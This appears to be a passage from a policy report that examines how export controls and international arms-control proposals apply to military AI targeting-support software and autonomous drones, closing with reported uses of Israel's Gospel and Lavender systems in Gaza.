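If an item is not on the Munitions List, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an export control classification number, or ECCN. Some entries cover military items less sensitive than those on the Munitions List. Steptoe's *Critical updates to certain US export controls for UAVs*, a law firm's note, explains that the military aircraft entry, 9A610, includes drones that the Munitions List does not describe, along with certain specially designed propellers, chargers and carrying cases. An item that is subject to the EAR but not covered by any entry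 is known as EAR99 and usually needs a licence only for particular destinations, users or uses.

End-use controls are export rules that depend on who will use an item and for what. The US rules are in part 744 of the EAR, and the one on military end use matters most for support software. Commerce broadened the definition of military end use in 2020, and it includes anything that supports or contributes to the operation of military items. Military end users include armed forces, national police and government intelligence organisations. The rule applies only to certain countries. For Russia it has covered everything subject to the EAR, but for China only a list of items, with stricter rules for military intelligence.

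A commercial version of the supply planner, made for parcel companies, would probably be EAR99, and its maker could sell it to haulage firms in most countries without a licence. Selling the same program to the Russian army's logistics staff would require a licence. Whether a sale needs a licence can also depend on what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, knowing a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable, so the company cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask about a suspicious customer.

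### The imagery software control

In January 2020 the US Commerce Department imposed a control that applied directly to an intelligence tool. ECCN 0D521 covered software specially designed to train deep convolutional neural networks to analyse geospatial images and point clouds automatically, according to Akin Gump's *BIS publishes new 0Y521 control on certain machine learning* (2020). A convolutional network scans an image for patterns, and a point cloud is a set of measured points in three dimensions. Exporters needed a licence to send the software to any country except Canada.

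The control was narrow because it covered only software with all four of its listed features. The software had to offer a graphical interface in which users marked examples of an object, such as a vehicle. It also had to standardise the size, colour and rotation of those examples, train a network on them, and use the trained network to find matching objects in new imagery. A company could stay outside the control by having users label images in a separate program. The control was also limited to convolutional networks. In October 2020 Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which can classify images without convolutions.

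The control could also expire. When Commerce first extended it in January 2021, the trade lawyer Stuart Seidel noted that an item stays in this temporary series for one year unless officials extend the classification or move the item to another entry. Hogan Lovells' *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) explains that an extension also required the US government to have proposed multilateral controls. Without an extension or a permanent entry, the software would become EAR99. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control again, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls extended for geospatial imagery software* gives January 5, 2023, as the new end date.

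No later extension is publicly known, so the control appears to have lapsed. If it did, a company can now sell the training software to most civilian customers abroad without a licence. The end-use rules still apply, as does the Munitions List if the developers made the software specially for intelligence work.

### The model weights control

In January 2025, Commerce's AI Diffusion Rule created ECCN 4E091, a control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes two large exclusions, one for models whose weights anyone could download and one for closed models less powerful than the best downloadable ones. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also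 export controlled weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended US law to model weights that companies produced abroad if the weights met both a product test and a destination test.

The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor indicator of its military use. A model above the threshold might summarise intelligence reports or write advertising copy, while a detector that recognises tanks needs only a tiny fraction of that computing. The control would have covered the general-purpose model inside an advanced target ranker if that model was closed and above the threshold, but not the small classifier that guides the area-search drone to its target.

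Commerce never enforced the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would rescind the rule and had told staff not to enforce it. But GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it. GAO also decided that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. As far as is publicly known, Commerce has not formally repealed the original rule since then. The law firm Pillsbury concludes that companies are left to make "risk-based decisions for compliance".

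Alongside the withdrawal, Commerce issued a policy statement on the chips used to train AI. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) notes that the statement emphasises the catch-all controls in part 744. Controls on the most advanced chips also remained. The US government had thus stopped trying to control models as items, but it still restricted advanced chips and some of their uses.

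### The five test systems under US export law

| System | Likely classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Supply planner | Commerce, probably EAR99 if it has civilian customers too | The buyer and use decide whether it needs a licence |
| Image detector | Commerce if general-purpose; possibly the Munitions List if made for intelligence | What the developers designed it for |
| Target ranker | Probably the Munitions List | It links intelligence to howitzers |
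| Operator-assigned drone | Munitions List | It carries a warhead |
| Area-search drone | Munitions List | It carries a warhead |

The detector's classification also changes if a manufacturer builds it into a seeker specially designed for missiles or a multispectral imaging system that automatically identifies military targets, because both are on the Munitions List. The supply planner might need closer review if its developers wrote it only for armies, because the list includes some software that can simulate battle management.

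The ranker's classification is the same whether the officer spends twenty minutes on one entry or on the whole list. A licensing official could ask about review time when assessing a sale and attach conditions to the licence, but review time does not affect whether the exporter needs a licence.

### Wassenaar and the Arms Trade Treaty

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, to keep common lists of military and dual-use items, though each state makes its own licensing decisions. Its munitions list covers target acquisition, data fusion and recognition equipment specially designed for military use, as well as software specially designed both for military use and for command, control and intelligence. The target ranker fits that software entry at least as well as it fits any entry on the American list. A logistics planner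 made only for armies could also fit, if officials treat logistics as part of command.

Wassenaar's dual-use list once covered civilian drones with autonomous flight control and navigation, but since 2013 the main tests have been endurance and whether the drone can fly beyond the operator's natural vision. Autopilots had become common by then, so a test based on them would have covered many harmless aircraft. Members change the lists by consensus, so Russia can veto any new entry for military AI.

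China does not belong to Wassenaar but uses similar tests. Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reports that since November 18, exporters have needed licences for autopilots and engines specially designed for unmanned aircraft, and for drones with specified characteristics.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, covers fewer items but requires more of its members when they assess a sale. It applies to eight categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Before authorising an export, a member must assess the risk that the buyer will use the arms to commit serious violations of the law of war. The United States signed the treaty in 2013, never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it did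 not intend to join.

The treaty has no category for software, and its article on parts and components covers only exports that enable the recipient to assemble the listed weapons. A member could sell the target ranker without making the treaty's risk assessment, but would have to make one before selling the howitzers that carry out the ranker's fire orders. The member's national law may still require an assessment for both. Armed drones are easier to classify because the treaty bases its minimum definitions on a UN arms register, which counts remotely piloted vehicles as missiles if they can deliver a warhead at least 25 kilometres.

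### The missile regime and large drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which dates from 1987 and now has 35 members, restricts drones by payload and range. Its strictest category covers complete systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members review these exports with a strong presumption of denial. The US version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) includes reconnaissance and target drones in this category, as well as cruise missiles. A large unarmed surveillance drone can therefore be harder to export than a small area-search drone with a warhead and a range of 40 kilometres.

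The test suited the regime's original purpose of stopping the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It fitted drones less well, and the United States has loosened its interpretation twice. In 2020 it began treating some drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category. On September 15, 2025, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. Officials now decide each case under general arms transfer policy.

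Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact* (2025) reports that the 2025 change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. It is unclear why the earlier change had not already done so, since the MQ-9 flies at well under 800 kilometres an hour. Political willingness to sell may have mattered as much as the rule. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reports that the State Department promised its reviews would not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Neither the old interpretation nor the new one depends on whether the drone selects its own targets.

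### The European catch-all

The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, controls items on a common list based largely on Wassenaar's, and has a catch-all clause for items not on it. Under Article 4, an exporter needs authorisation if the authorities say that an unlisted item is or may be intended for military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such an intended use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation.

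Article 4 defines "military end use" more narrowly than the US rule does. Its definition covers building an item into military equipment, and using certain production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain military equipment. Suppose a European company sells an ordinary scheduling program to the headquarters of an embargoed army, which uses it to plan ammunition deliveries. Article 4 may not apply, because the army has not clearly built the program into a weapon or used it to make one. The US definition would be more likely to cover the sale because it refers to anything that supports the operation of military items. Sanctions on the country might block the sale in either case.

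Article 5 adds a catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the law of war. It could apply to software that identifies people from intercepted communications, but would be hard to apply to an image detector that finds vehicles.

### Cloud access and published models

Controls on items work best when the seller has to deliver something. If a foreign army sends pictures to an American server and receives them back with boxes drawn around the vehicles, the detector never leaves the United States. Commerce advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over the internet was not in itself an export under the EAR, because the provider did not ship or transmit the controlled item to the customer. The EAR do restrict how Americans may support military-intelligence users in certain countries, and in its 2025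 statement Commerce warned about renting out advanced chips to train models for such users. These rules depend on what the provider knows about its customer.

The ITAR restrict remote access more tightly. Helping foreigners use a defense article can be a "defense service", which needs approval even if no hardware or code crosses a border. A company that ran the target ranker for a foreign army from a data centre in Virginia would therefore take a serious legal risk. One that offered the same army a general-purpose language model might not, depending on how much help it gave with targeting.

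Export controls also have a gap for published software. Such software is mostly outside the EAR, and Wassenaar's dual-use list exempts software in the public domain. The AI Diffusion Rule also exempted models with widely available weights. These exemptions are practical, because a licence requirement cannot keep a file from a buyer who has already downloaded it. But the rule also excluded closed models weaker than the best open ones, so every strong open release would have shrunk the control further. A developer can train an open image model on pictures of tanks and produce a capable detector without importing anything that needs a licence.

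### What officials can verify

Exporters and officials can verify some facts about a buyer, such as its address, owners and previous purchases, and ask whether an order makes sense for its stated business. Kharon, which sells risk data, advises exporters of AI chips to look for hidden Chinese ownership and to verify what customers say about their intended use. For the most sensitive items on the Munitions List, the foreign buyer must sign a certificate promising not to resell or transfer them without permission. Under the Blue Lantern programme, US embassy staff check some buyers before the State Department grants a licence, and some shipments after delivery.

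These methods work better for drones than for software. An inspector can count drones in a warehouse and compare their serial numbers with the licence, but a buyer who copies the target ranker for a neighbouring army can still show the inspector the original. The exporter can make copying harder by tying the software to particular machines or requiring it to contact the exporter's server regularly. Many armies would object to giving a foreign company that much control over software they need in wartime, for the reasons the Pentagon gave in its dispute with Anthropic.

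Checking how people use a system is even harder. A licence could require an officer to examine the imagery before approving each target, but an inspector who visited a year later would need reliable records of what the officer saw and for how long, and few armies would let a foreign government read those. The buyer might also change the system. The maker would need approval to send an update that turned the operator-assigned drone into an area-search drone, but if the buyer's own engineers wrote the update, there would be no export to license, and the drone would look the same from the outside.

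The United States may soon review some sales less closely in advance. On December 3, 2026, a senior State Department official said the department was working on a general licence under the ITAR to "pre-approve" transfers of certain items to trusted allies (Brunnstrom, 2026, *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*). If such a licence covered targeting software, officials would no longer examine each sale to those allies beforehand, and the conditions on use would have to be in the general licence itself.

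## Do international proposals reach decision support?

International rules could bind many countries at once, whereas an export licence binds one buyer and Directive 3000.09 binds one military. Governments discuss such rules on two tracks. The first covers lethal autonomous weapons but not decision support, and runs mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The second covers military AI in general, including decision support, and consists of a US-led declaration, a series of summits and votes in the UN General Assembly. The documents from this second track create no legal duties.

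### The expert group's draft

The CCW is a framework to which its members attach protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a new protocol. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts to draw up elements of an "instrument", without settling whether it would be a treaty. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years, while its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a single draft known as the rolling text. He told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted the resulting text by consensus on September 4, 2026.

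*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the rolling text of June 5, 2026, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components". Together, the weapons and components must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operating the system".

By the last day of the talks, the wording had become "is capable of". According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that the phrase refers to what a system can do, and that the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, lets a weapon count as semi-autonomous because of how its developers intend it to work. A manufacturer that built a drone able to pick its own targets, but never offered that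 as a mode, could therefore argue more easily under the directive than under the Geneva wording that the drone was not an autonomous weapon.

### What "identify", "select" and "engage" leave out

For decision support, the key word is "engage." Sari finds that every wording put to the group required this function. A program that finds a hundred vehicles, ranks them and recommends a weapon for each does not engage any of them, so on its own it falls outside the description.

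States have argued much more about the other two verbs. In 2014 the ICRC listed four critical functions, which were acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A year later it included detection, identification and tracking under "select". Britain drew a finer distinction in 2018, suggesting that Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, detects targets that match parameters set by its controller but cannot both detect and select them on its own reasoning. By that logic the area-search drone might not select anything either, since its operator specifies the model of tank and the drone only finds one. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (version of December 18, 2025) rules out this argument by specifying that a system still counts as an autonomous weapon if a human operator sets the target's parameters.

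The conjunctions in the draft also affect which weapons it covers. The November 2024 version read "identify and/or select, and engage", so a weapon qualified if it did either of the first two things and then attacked. The December 2025 and June 2026 versions require all three. Suppose an operator gives a drone a photograph of one particular command vehicle and sends it to find that vehicle. The drone identifies and engages the target, but a person selected it. The 2024 wording would cover this drone, but the later wording probably would not. None of the versions covers software that only recommends targets, because they all require the system to engage as well.

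The draft leaves out much of target selection, as Sari's account of NATO doctrine shows. Staff gather candidate targets, describe and assess them, check the intelligence, decide whether each is a lawful objective, and rank those that remain. The crew then confirms that it is looking at the right target before firing. A weapon in flight has limited sensors and computing power, so for the foreseeable future it will do only this last step, by matching sensor data to a profile. Headquarters software already helps with several of the earlier steps. The draft therefore covers a machine that makes the final match, but not one that decides which vehicles people consider.

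The usual reason for leaving out support software is that a person still decides whether to act on it, although Sari notes that some systems may narrow that decision to confirmation. Including such software would also have made an already difficult negotiation harder. The group's mandate covered technologies "in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems", so a delegation that wanted to add analysts' software would have had to persuade every other member that it belonged there.

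The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records eight delegations in a row, from Germany to New Zealand, commenting on the wording of the description at the final session. None of them asked to add target recommendations. They argued about whether a weapon must be lethal and about targets that people choose beforehand. Opponents of such an addition did not need an explicit exclusion either. A 2025 US working paper analysed autonomous weapons as weapon systems that apply force, and the draft articles that the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea put forward in 2023 refer to weapon systems throughout.

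The phrase "functionally integrated technological components" in the CCW text covers some software outside the munition. As Sari reads it, the autonomous functions may be in the weapon, in its supporting equipment, or in both. A ranking program at headquarters could therefore be part of a lethal autonomous weapon system if it sent targets to a launcher that fired without human involvement. Under Directive 3000.09, this point depends on a dictionary definition of "weapon system". The CCW text is better here because the computer's location does not affect whether it is covered.

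### Targets that people have already chosen

The June draft also excluded a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" that it will engage. This keeps ordinary guided missiles out of the description, but several states thought the exclusion was too broad.

Ireland called the exclusion a loophole. What the operator knew at launch becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack, and Ireland, Panama, Nigeria and New Zealand were receptive. Bangladesh, Colombia and Panama preferred "group of specific targets" to the chair's wording, "specific group of targets". Their wording would make clear that a person had chosen every member of the group. South Korea and Spain were content with the chair's version.

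The chair's version survived, with an explanation that brings it close to the American definition. On the last day, the chair, In den Bosch, recorded that the phrase means a grouping that the attackers "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. A category within which the system finds its own targets does not qualify. The area-search drone is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon system, and a swarm sent against one formation of ten tanks is not. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, the explanation helps no more than Directive 3000.09 does, because it sets no limit on how long before the strike the attackers may have chosen the formation.

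This exclusion has a consequence for decision support that attracted little attention, because people may use software to determine a target. Suppose the target ranker proposes a truck, an officer approves it within seconds, and an operator then assigns a drone to it. The description covers neither the ranker, which engages nothing, nor the drone, because a person determined its target. The chair's explanation distinguished formations from categories and did not set a standard for how carefully officers must think, though its word "themselves" would give some support to a delegate who argued that an officer who merely agrees has not "determined" anything.

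### What the negotiators removed

Under the December 2025 draft, states were to test systems in realistic simulations of their use, train operators in what the systems could and could not do, provide interfaces that people could understand, and prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". These safeguards would also work well for a system that ranks recommendations for an officer. Automation bias is a more obvious danger for an officer with forty recommendations on a screen than for someone who launches a drone and leaves it to search, but the draft's measure against it covered only the drone.

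The text became weaker over the following months. In March the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Late in the final week, in den Bosch removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. According to another United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Armenia regretted that the revised text did not address transfers, which matter most for export licensing.

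The largest cuts came on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced out several provisions, including one for humans to review targets that AI had selected. Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026) adds from the Post's account that language on predictable and reliable operation and a reference to ethics were also cut. According to the same account, the meeting was closed, with the UN's cameras off and civil society excluded. The Americans and Russians each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

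A duty to review AI-selected targets before a strike would have been the text's closest thing to a rule for decision support. It also fits oddly in a text on autonomous weapons, because a weapon is hardly autonomous if a person reviews every target. The actual wording may have been less absolute than the press summaries. For instance, the December draft called for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. An operator could do this before launch without seeing each target.

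According to the Xinhua account, much of what disappeared resembles the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The United States could, without contradiction, consider these policies sensible for itself and still hold that no treaty should impose them. But the directive is under revision, and an international text would have preserved some of these policies if Washington dropped them.

The final elements still require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law. Turkey accepted them on the understanding that they create no new legal standard and do not demand constant direct control of a weapon. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the result was well below its expectations but a solid basis for negotiating a protocol.

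### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's members had to decide at their Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from November 16 to 21, whether to start those negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the week. Early on, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Friday the proposal had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text referred to negotiating an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to "negotiate" and reportedly also to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms had been removed by half past three.

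The members agreed that the expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the agreement a "significant step forward", according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreement at least commits members to work on a text, and the September elements give them a starting point. But the United States and Russia can each veto the content and the legal form, so the next two years seem unlikely to produce stronger rules than the last three.

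The new mandate still concerns lethal autonomous weapons. In theory, its vague wording would let the group add targeting software if everyone agreed. But states that have spent years defending a description of weapons have little reason to reopen it, and opponents of a treaty could use a wider scope to cause further delay.

### The General Assembly's two sets of resolutions

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no country can block its resolutions, but they are only recommendations. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and a second a year later, which led to informal consultations in New York. A third, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (resolution 80/57 of December 2025), welcomed the rolling text as a "significant milestone". The United States supported the 2024 resolution but joined Russia in voting against the 2025 one. These resolutions encourage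 work on autonomous weapons, the CCW's subject, but do not extend it to software that advises people.

The other set begins with resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea proposed. The Assembly adopted it in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. It affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout the technology's life cycle and asks the secretary-general to collect governments' views, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Decision support falls within that focus, although the resolution does not single it out. A follow-up in December 2025 arranged informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026.

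Holding separate talks on military support AI lets states discuss logistics, intelligence and targeting software without reopening the definition of a weapon, and include countries that dislike the CCW talks. But once the subject has its own reports and exchanges, it is unlikely to move into the talks where states might eventually write a treaty.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

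The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. Its definition of AI includes making predictions and generating recommendations, including in purely digital systems, though it does not use the term "decision support". The target ranker, the supply planner and the image detector all fit that definition well.

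Under the declaration, endorsing states should test each system against defined uses and be able to switch it off, much as the Pentagon's 2020 principles require. Personnel should learn the system's limits so they can make judgements in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications, including but not limited to weapons. For the ranker, this last measure goes further than the Pentagon's own directive, which would not require senior review of it on any reading. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors, and each government decides which of its applications have high consequences.

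The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague in the same month as the declaration. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action there. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that mentions AI-enabled decision-support systems in combat operations alongside AI-enabled weapons. It calls for appropriate human involvement, testing, legal reviews and training. Sixty-one countries endorsed it, but China did not.

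The latest summit, in A Coruña, Spain, ended in February 2026 with a document called Pathways to Action. It covers military AI in general and calls for human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, fewer than had endorsed the less detailed documents from earlier summits. The United States and China did not endorse it.

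| Document | Does it cover decision support? | What it asks of states | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group's elements, 2026 | Only as part of a system that can attack without human intervention | Human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, accountability | No |
| General Assembly resolution 80/57, 2025 | No; it concerns autonomous weapons | Support for the CCW work | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes, but not by name | Senior oversight, testing, training, a way to switch systems off | No |
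| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Yes, by name | Human involvement, testing, legal reviews, training | No |
| REAIM Pathways, 2026 | Yes, as military AI in general | Risk assessments, testing, training, clear chains of command | No |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239, 2024 | Yes, but not by name | Views and further discussion | No |

### Where the main parties stand

The United States prefers voluntary norms and for a time led efforts to write them, but it has since become less willing to endorse even those. Its absence from the A Coruña document matters more for decision support than its position in the CCW, because only voluntary documents currently cover ranking software and the American military uses such software widely.

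Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions on autonomous weapons. It argued that existing law applies fully, that these weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. It also opposes moving the subject out of the CCW, where it has a veto. Its vote against resolution 79/239 suggests that it is no more supportive of the broader UN work on military AI.

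China supports rules in principle but has proposed a very narrow ban. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon. The weapon carries enough force to kill, works without human intervention or control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately regardless of conditions or targets, and learns by itself to do more than people expected. A weapon apparently needs all five to count as unacceptable. The area-search drone has the first two at most, because its time limit ends the mission, it attacks only one model of tank, and it does not learn in flight. Adding an off switch would take almost any weapon out of the category, and few armies would want a weapon without one.

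The ranker has none of China's five features, because it carries no explosive and an officer can ignore it. At the September preparatory meeting, China asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate for further work and offered no new definition.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol at the review conference. Support for their position had grown quickly. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025 when it called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 a year later. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW members among them. By the middle of the review conference, it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Since most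 of these governments want to start from the rolling text, they are asking for a treaty that leaves decision support out. They may well think they could not get a treaty otherwise.

Stop Killer Robots wants meaningful human control over weapons and a ban on autonomous systems that target people. In April 2024 it said that, based on the published reports, Lavender, an Israeli program that recommended people as targets, was not an autonomous weapon, but that such programs raised serious concerns about automation bias and the loss of human control. After the review conference, its director, Nicole van Rooijen, described autonomous weapons technology as "including AI in the targeting cycle", which is broader than any wording in the CCW text.

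### The ICRC's separate recommendations

The ICRC has considered both autonomous weapons and decision support systems in detail and treats them differently. It wants binding law for autonomous weapons. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting those designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a civilian lorry carrying ammunition is one only because of its current use, which a classifier can rarely judge from the lorry's shape.

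If states adopted both recommendations, a crew could still use the area-search drone against tanks, but not against lorries or individual soldiers. The ranker could still list all three as targets, and an officer could approve them.

The ICRC has made recommendations to governments and armed forces about AI in decisions to use force, but it has not proposed treaty text on the subject. Above all, it wants software to support human decisions, not replace them. The people who plan and approve attacks must make the legal judgements themselves, so they need to know enough about the data and limits behind a recommendation to question it. The ICRC also wants testing and training against automation bias, and it warns against using the software simply to go faster when commanders could spend the time saved checking for civilians. It opposes any use of AI in nuclear command.

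These recommendations would distinguish between the two headquarters with identical rankers, which almost none of the rules examined so far can do. The officer who opens the imagery and consults a lawyer is making the judgement the ICRC asks for, while the one who clears the whole list in twenty minutes probably is not. The recommendations are harder to turn into a treaty than a ban on a type of weapon, because compliance depends on how officers review the list, which foreign inspectors will not be there to see.

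Sari raises a difficulty with the ICRC's approach to weapons that helps explain the contrast. The ICRC suggests that an operator must finish verifying the target before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that the duty concerns the actual vehicle attacked, so nobody can complete it until the weapon has found one. An officer using the ranker can complete it before the attack because the vehicle is already on the screen. Decision support therefore lets a person carry out the full legal check, but the ICRC is concerned that people will not do it.

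### Europe's military exclusions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but it does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the ranker. An image detector sold to both insurers and armies is not exclusively military, so its maker must still meet whatever duties the Act attaches to the civilian product.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems cover software that ranks job applicants, which must be designed so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias. Under the military exclusion, a European company that sold one program for ranking applicants and another for ranking artillery targets would have to meet that requirement only for the first. The EU excluded military systems because its treaties leave national security to the member states and the law of war already governs attacks. But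 the law of war sets duties for the attacker and has no design standards for the targeting software's interface.

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 members, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. It is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries outside Europe can join. The convention excludes all matters relating to national defence. States also need not apply it to national security activities, but in those activities they must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

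### The target ranker on both tracks

In its ordinary form, the ranker is outside the CCW description because an officer approves each target and, in most artillery units, a crew then loads and fires the gun. Automating the gun would leave only the officer's approval. If the force also let the ranker send its top entry straight to a robotic launcher, no human would intervene between identification and attack, and the software and launcher together would be a lethal autonomous weapon system.

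A target-ranking system with an automatic mode that officers keep switched off is harder to classify. When connected to a robotic launcher, it can attack without them, and under the chair's explanation that capability decides whether the rules apply. But the exclusion for targets chosen by a person depends on who determines the target in a particular attack. The same equipment could therefore be outside the rules when an officer picks a truck, and inside them an hour later when the officer turns on the automatic mode during a bombardment. A state could reasonably apply the safeguards all the time, since it would have to test the automatic mode before anyone used it. The chair's explanation supports that reading, but it is not itself a rule.

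On the broader track, the Political Declaration and the REAIM documents cover the ranker in every configuration, including those without an automatic mode. A government that had endorsed them would find it hard to defend using the ranker in the hurried headquarters, where the officer has no time to make a judgement in context. But it would not have to defend this to anyone in particular, because the documents do not require states to report how their officers use such software and provide no procedure for another government to complain.

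## What have targeting support systems done in war?

Governments do not have to disclose how their officers use targeting software, so the public learns about it mostly from journalists, leaks and occasional official remarks. The fullest accounts concern Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the US war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Israeli and US officials confirm that their forces used AI to help with targeting, but how carefully people checked the AI's output is much less certain.

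### The Gospel and Lavender

Israeli intelligence officers have described three systems to reporters. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, identifies buildings that militants may be using, and Lavender identifies people. Where's Daddy? tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the army when they return home, often to their families. A 2023 investigation, summarised in The Conversation, found that the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically" and quoted a former intelligence officer who called it "a mass assassination factory".

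Most of the detail about Lavender comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an article that the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call published on April 3, 2024. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these systems. In their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the habits of known militants, such as changing phones often, and looked for them in other people. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target, and officers could change the threshold. At its longest, the list of potential targets held as many as 37,000 people.

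About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had flagged by hand and found that about 90% were linked to the armed groups. According to Abraham's sources, the army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had flagged someone. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

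If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. How many of them the army attacked is not publicly known. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could clear all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, while spending 20 minutes on each would take more than four years. The error rate covered only mistakes about whether someone had links to an armed group. Attacking a correctly identified person could still be unlawful if officers expected excessive civilian deaths, a serious danger when they waited for people to go home.

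### What the Israeli army denies

The army confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but rejected the claim that machines were choosing whom to kill. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports the army's position that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a statement to the Guardian, the army described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people forces could attack.

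These accounts are partly compatible. If an officer has to approve every name, Lavender is formally advisory, even when the officer takes 20 seconds. The dispute is about how officers used it. Records of how long they looked at each name and how often they rejected one would help considerably to settle it, but the army is not known to have published any.

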